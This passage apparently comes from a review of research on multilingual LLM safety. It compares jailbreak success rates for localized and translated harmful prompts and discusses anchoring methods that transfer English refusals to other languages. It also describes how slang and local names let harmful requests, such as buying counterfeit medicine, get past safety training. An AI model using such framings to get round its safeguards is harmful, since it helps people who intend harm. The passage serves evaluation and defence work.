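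This example is more dramatic than the overall results. Localized prompts succeeded less often than ordinary translations for most of the larger models and more often for a few, including Apertus-8B. They differ from the translations in wording as well as in names, so Neuwinger and colleagues separated the two in 12 languages. These are the attack success rates:

| Prompt | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
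|---|---|---|
| Generic names, original wording | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Local names, original wording | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Local names, new wording | 13.9% | 14.4% |

Using local names instead of generic ones hardly changed how often the models complied, but it changed which requests they complied with. Of the requests that succeeded with at least one kind of name, fewer than half succeeded with both, about a quarter only with local names, and around three in ten only with generic ones.

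Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that localized prompts expose failures that translation alone cannot. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because any new set of names might expose new failures. In another of their analyses, testing a single set of generic names missed roughly half of the requests that would have succeeded with at least one set. A fairer comparison would test the local names against a second set of generic names. Local names can also make a request more harmful than the generic version, as in the German example.

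MSafeTemp also has a limit that better statistics can't fix: every request in it began in English. Filling in a template's blanks can replace "classmate" with "naturalized citizen", but it can't add a kind of harm that was missing from the English source. Only 27% of the templates in the main test set had a blank that a local name could fill. To find harms missing from the English source, local people need to write requests from scratch. Neuwinger and colleagues point to recent test sets grounded in Indonesian, Southeast Asian and African settings.

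How much an English anchor helps with such harms depends on whether the model recognizes them in English. If a request is for help harassing a group known only in one country, the model may refuse the English version because harassment is familiar, and that refusal can transfer. But suppose a slang word for a counterfeit medicine literally means "tea". The English translation is then a question about where to buy tea in bulk, which the model should answer helpfully. MPO would take its target from a meaningless English margin, and MLC would make the model represent the request more like a question about tea. In self-distillation, the teacher also sees the original wording, so it has a better chance of detecting the harm, but it is instructed to reason in English.

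If the model already refuses the slang version of a request in the target language, anchoring it to its English response to a literal translation could even weaken that refusal. Developers could replace literal translations with English explanations of what the request means locally, which would make its meaning clear in the anchor. This would require local expertise for each language, an expense that anchoring was meant to avoid.

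Training directly on localized prompts reduced Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on localized requests from 14.0% to 0.7% in the training languages and from 10.5% to 1.3% in held-out ones. But the training data included about 39,000 localized prompts with refusals, so the result doesn't show how much English training alone would lower the rate.

### Which models researchers have tested

The main results for MPO, self-distillation and MLC come from open-weight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion, but with ordinary DPO. In their experiments and those of Bu and colleagues, transfer from English changed with model size, but not always in the same direction. Results for small models are therefore a poor basis for predicting what anchoring would do in a frontier model.

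There is even less evidence about reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which can reason. Neuwinger and colleagues tested the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B without training it, and turned reasoning off for Qwen3.5-9B in their jailbreak test. In that test they also removed any reasoning before judging the answers, so harmful details that appeared only in the reasoning would not have counted. Testers should score the reasoning and the answer separately, especially if users can see both.

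Reasoning may also change how well a method works. MLC aligns the hidden state that determines the first token after the prompt. In an ordinary model, that token often begins a refusal, but in a reasoning model it begins the chain of thought, and the decision to refuse may come hundreds of tokens later.

MultiJail, PKU-SafeRLHF and MSafeTemp all test single requests. They don't show whether a model stays safe over a long conversation in Swahili, or when it works as an agent and reads a Swahili document that contains harmful instructions.
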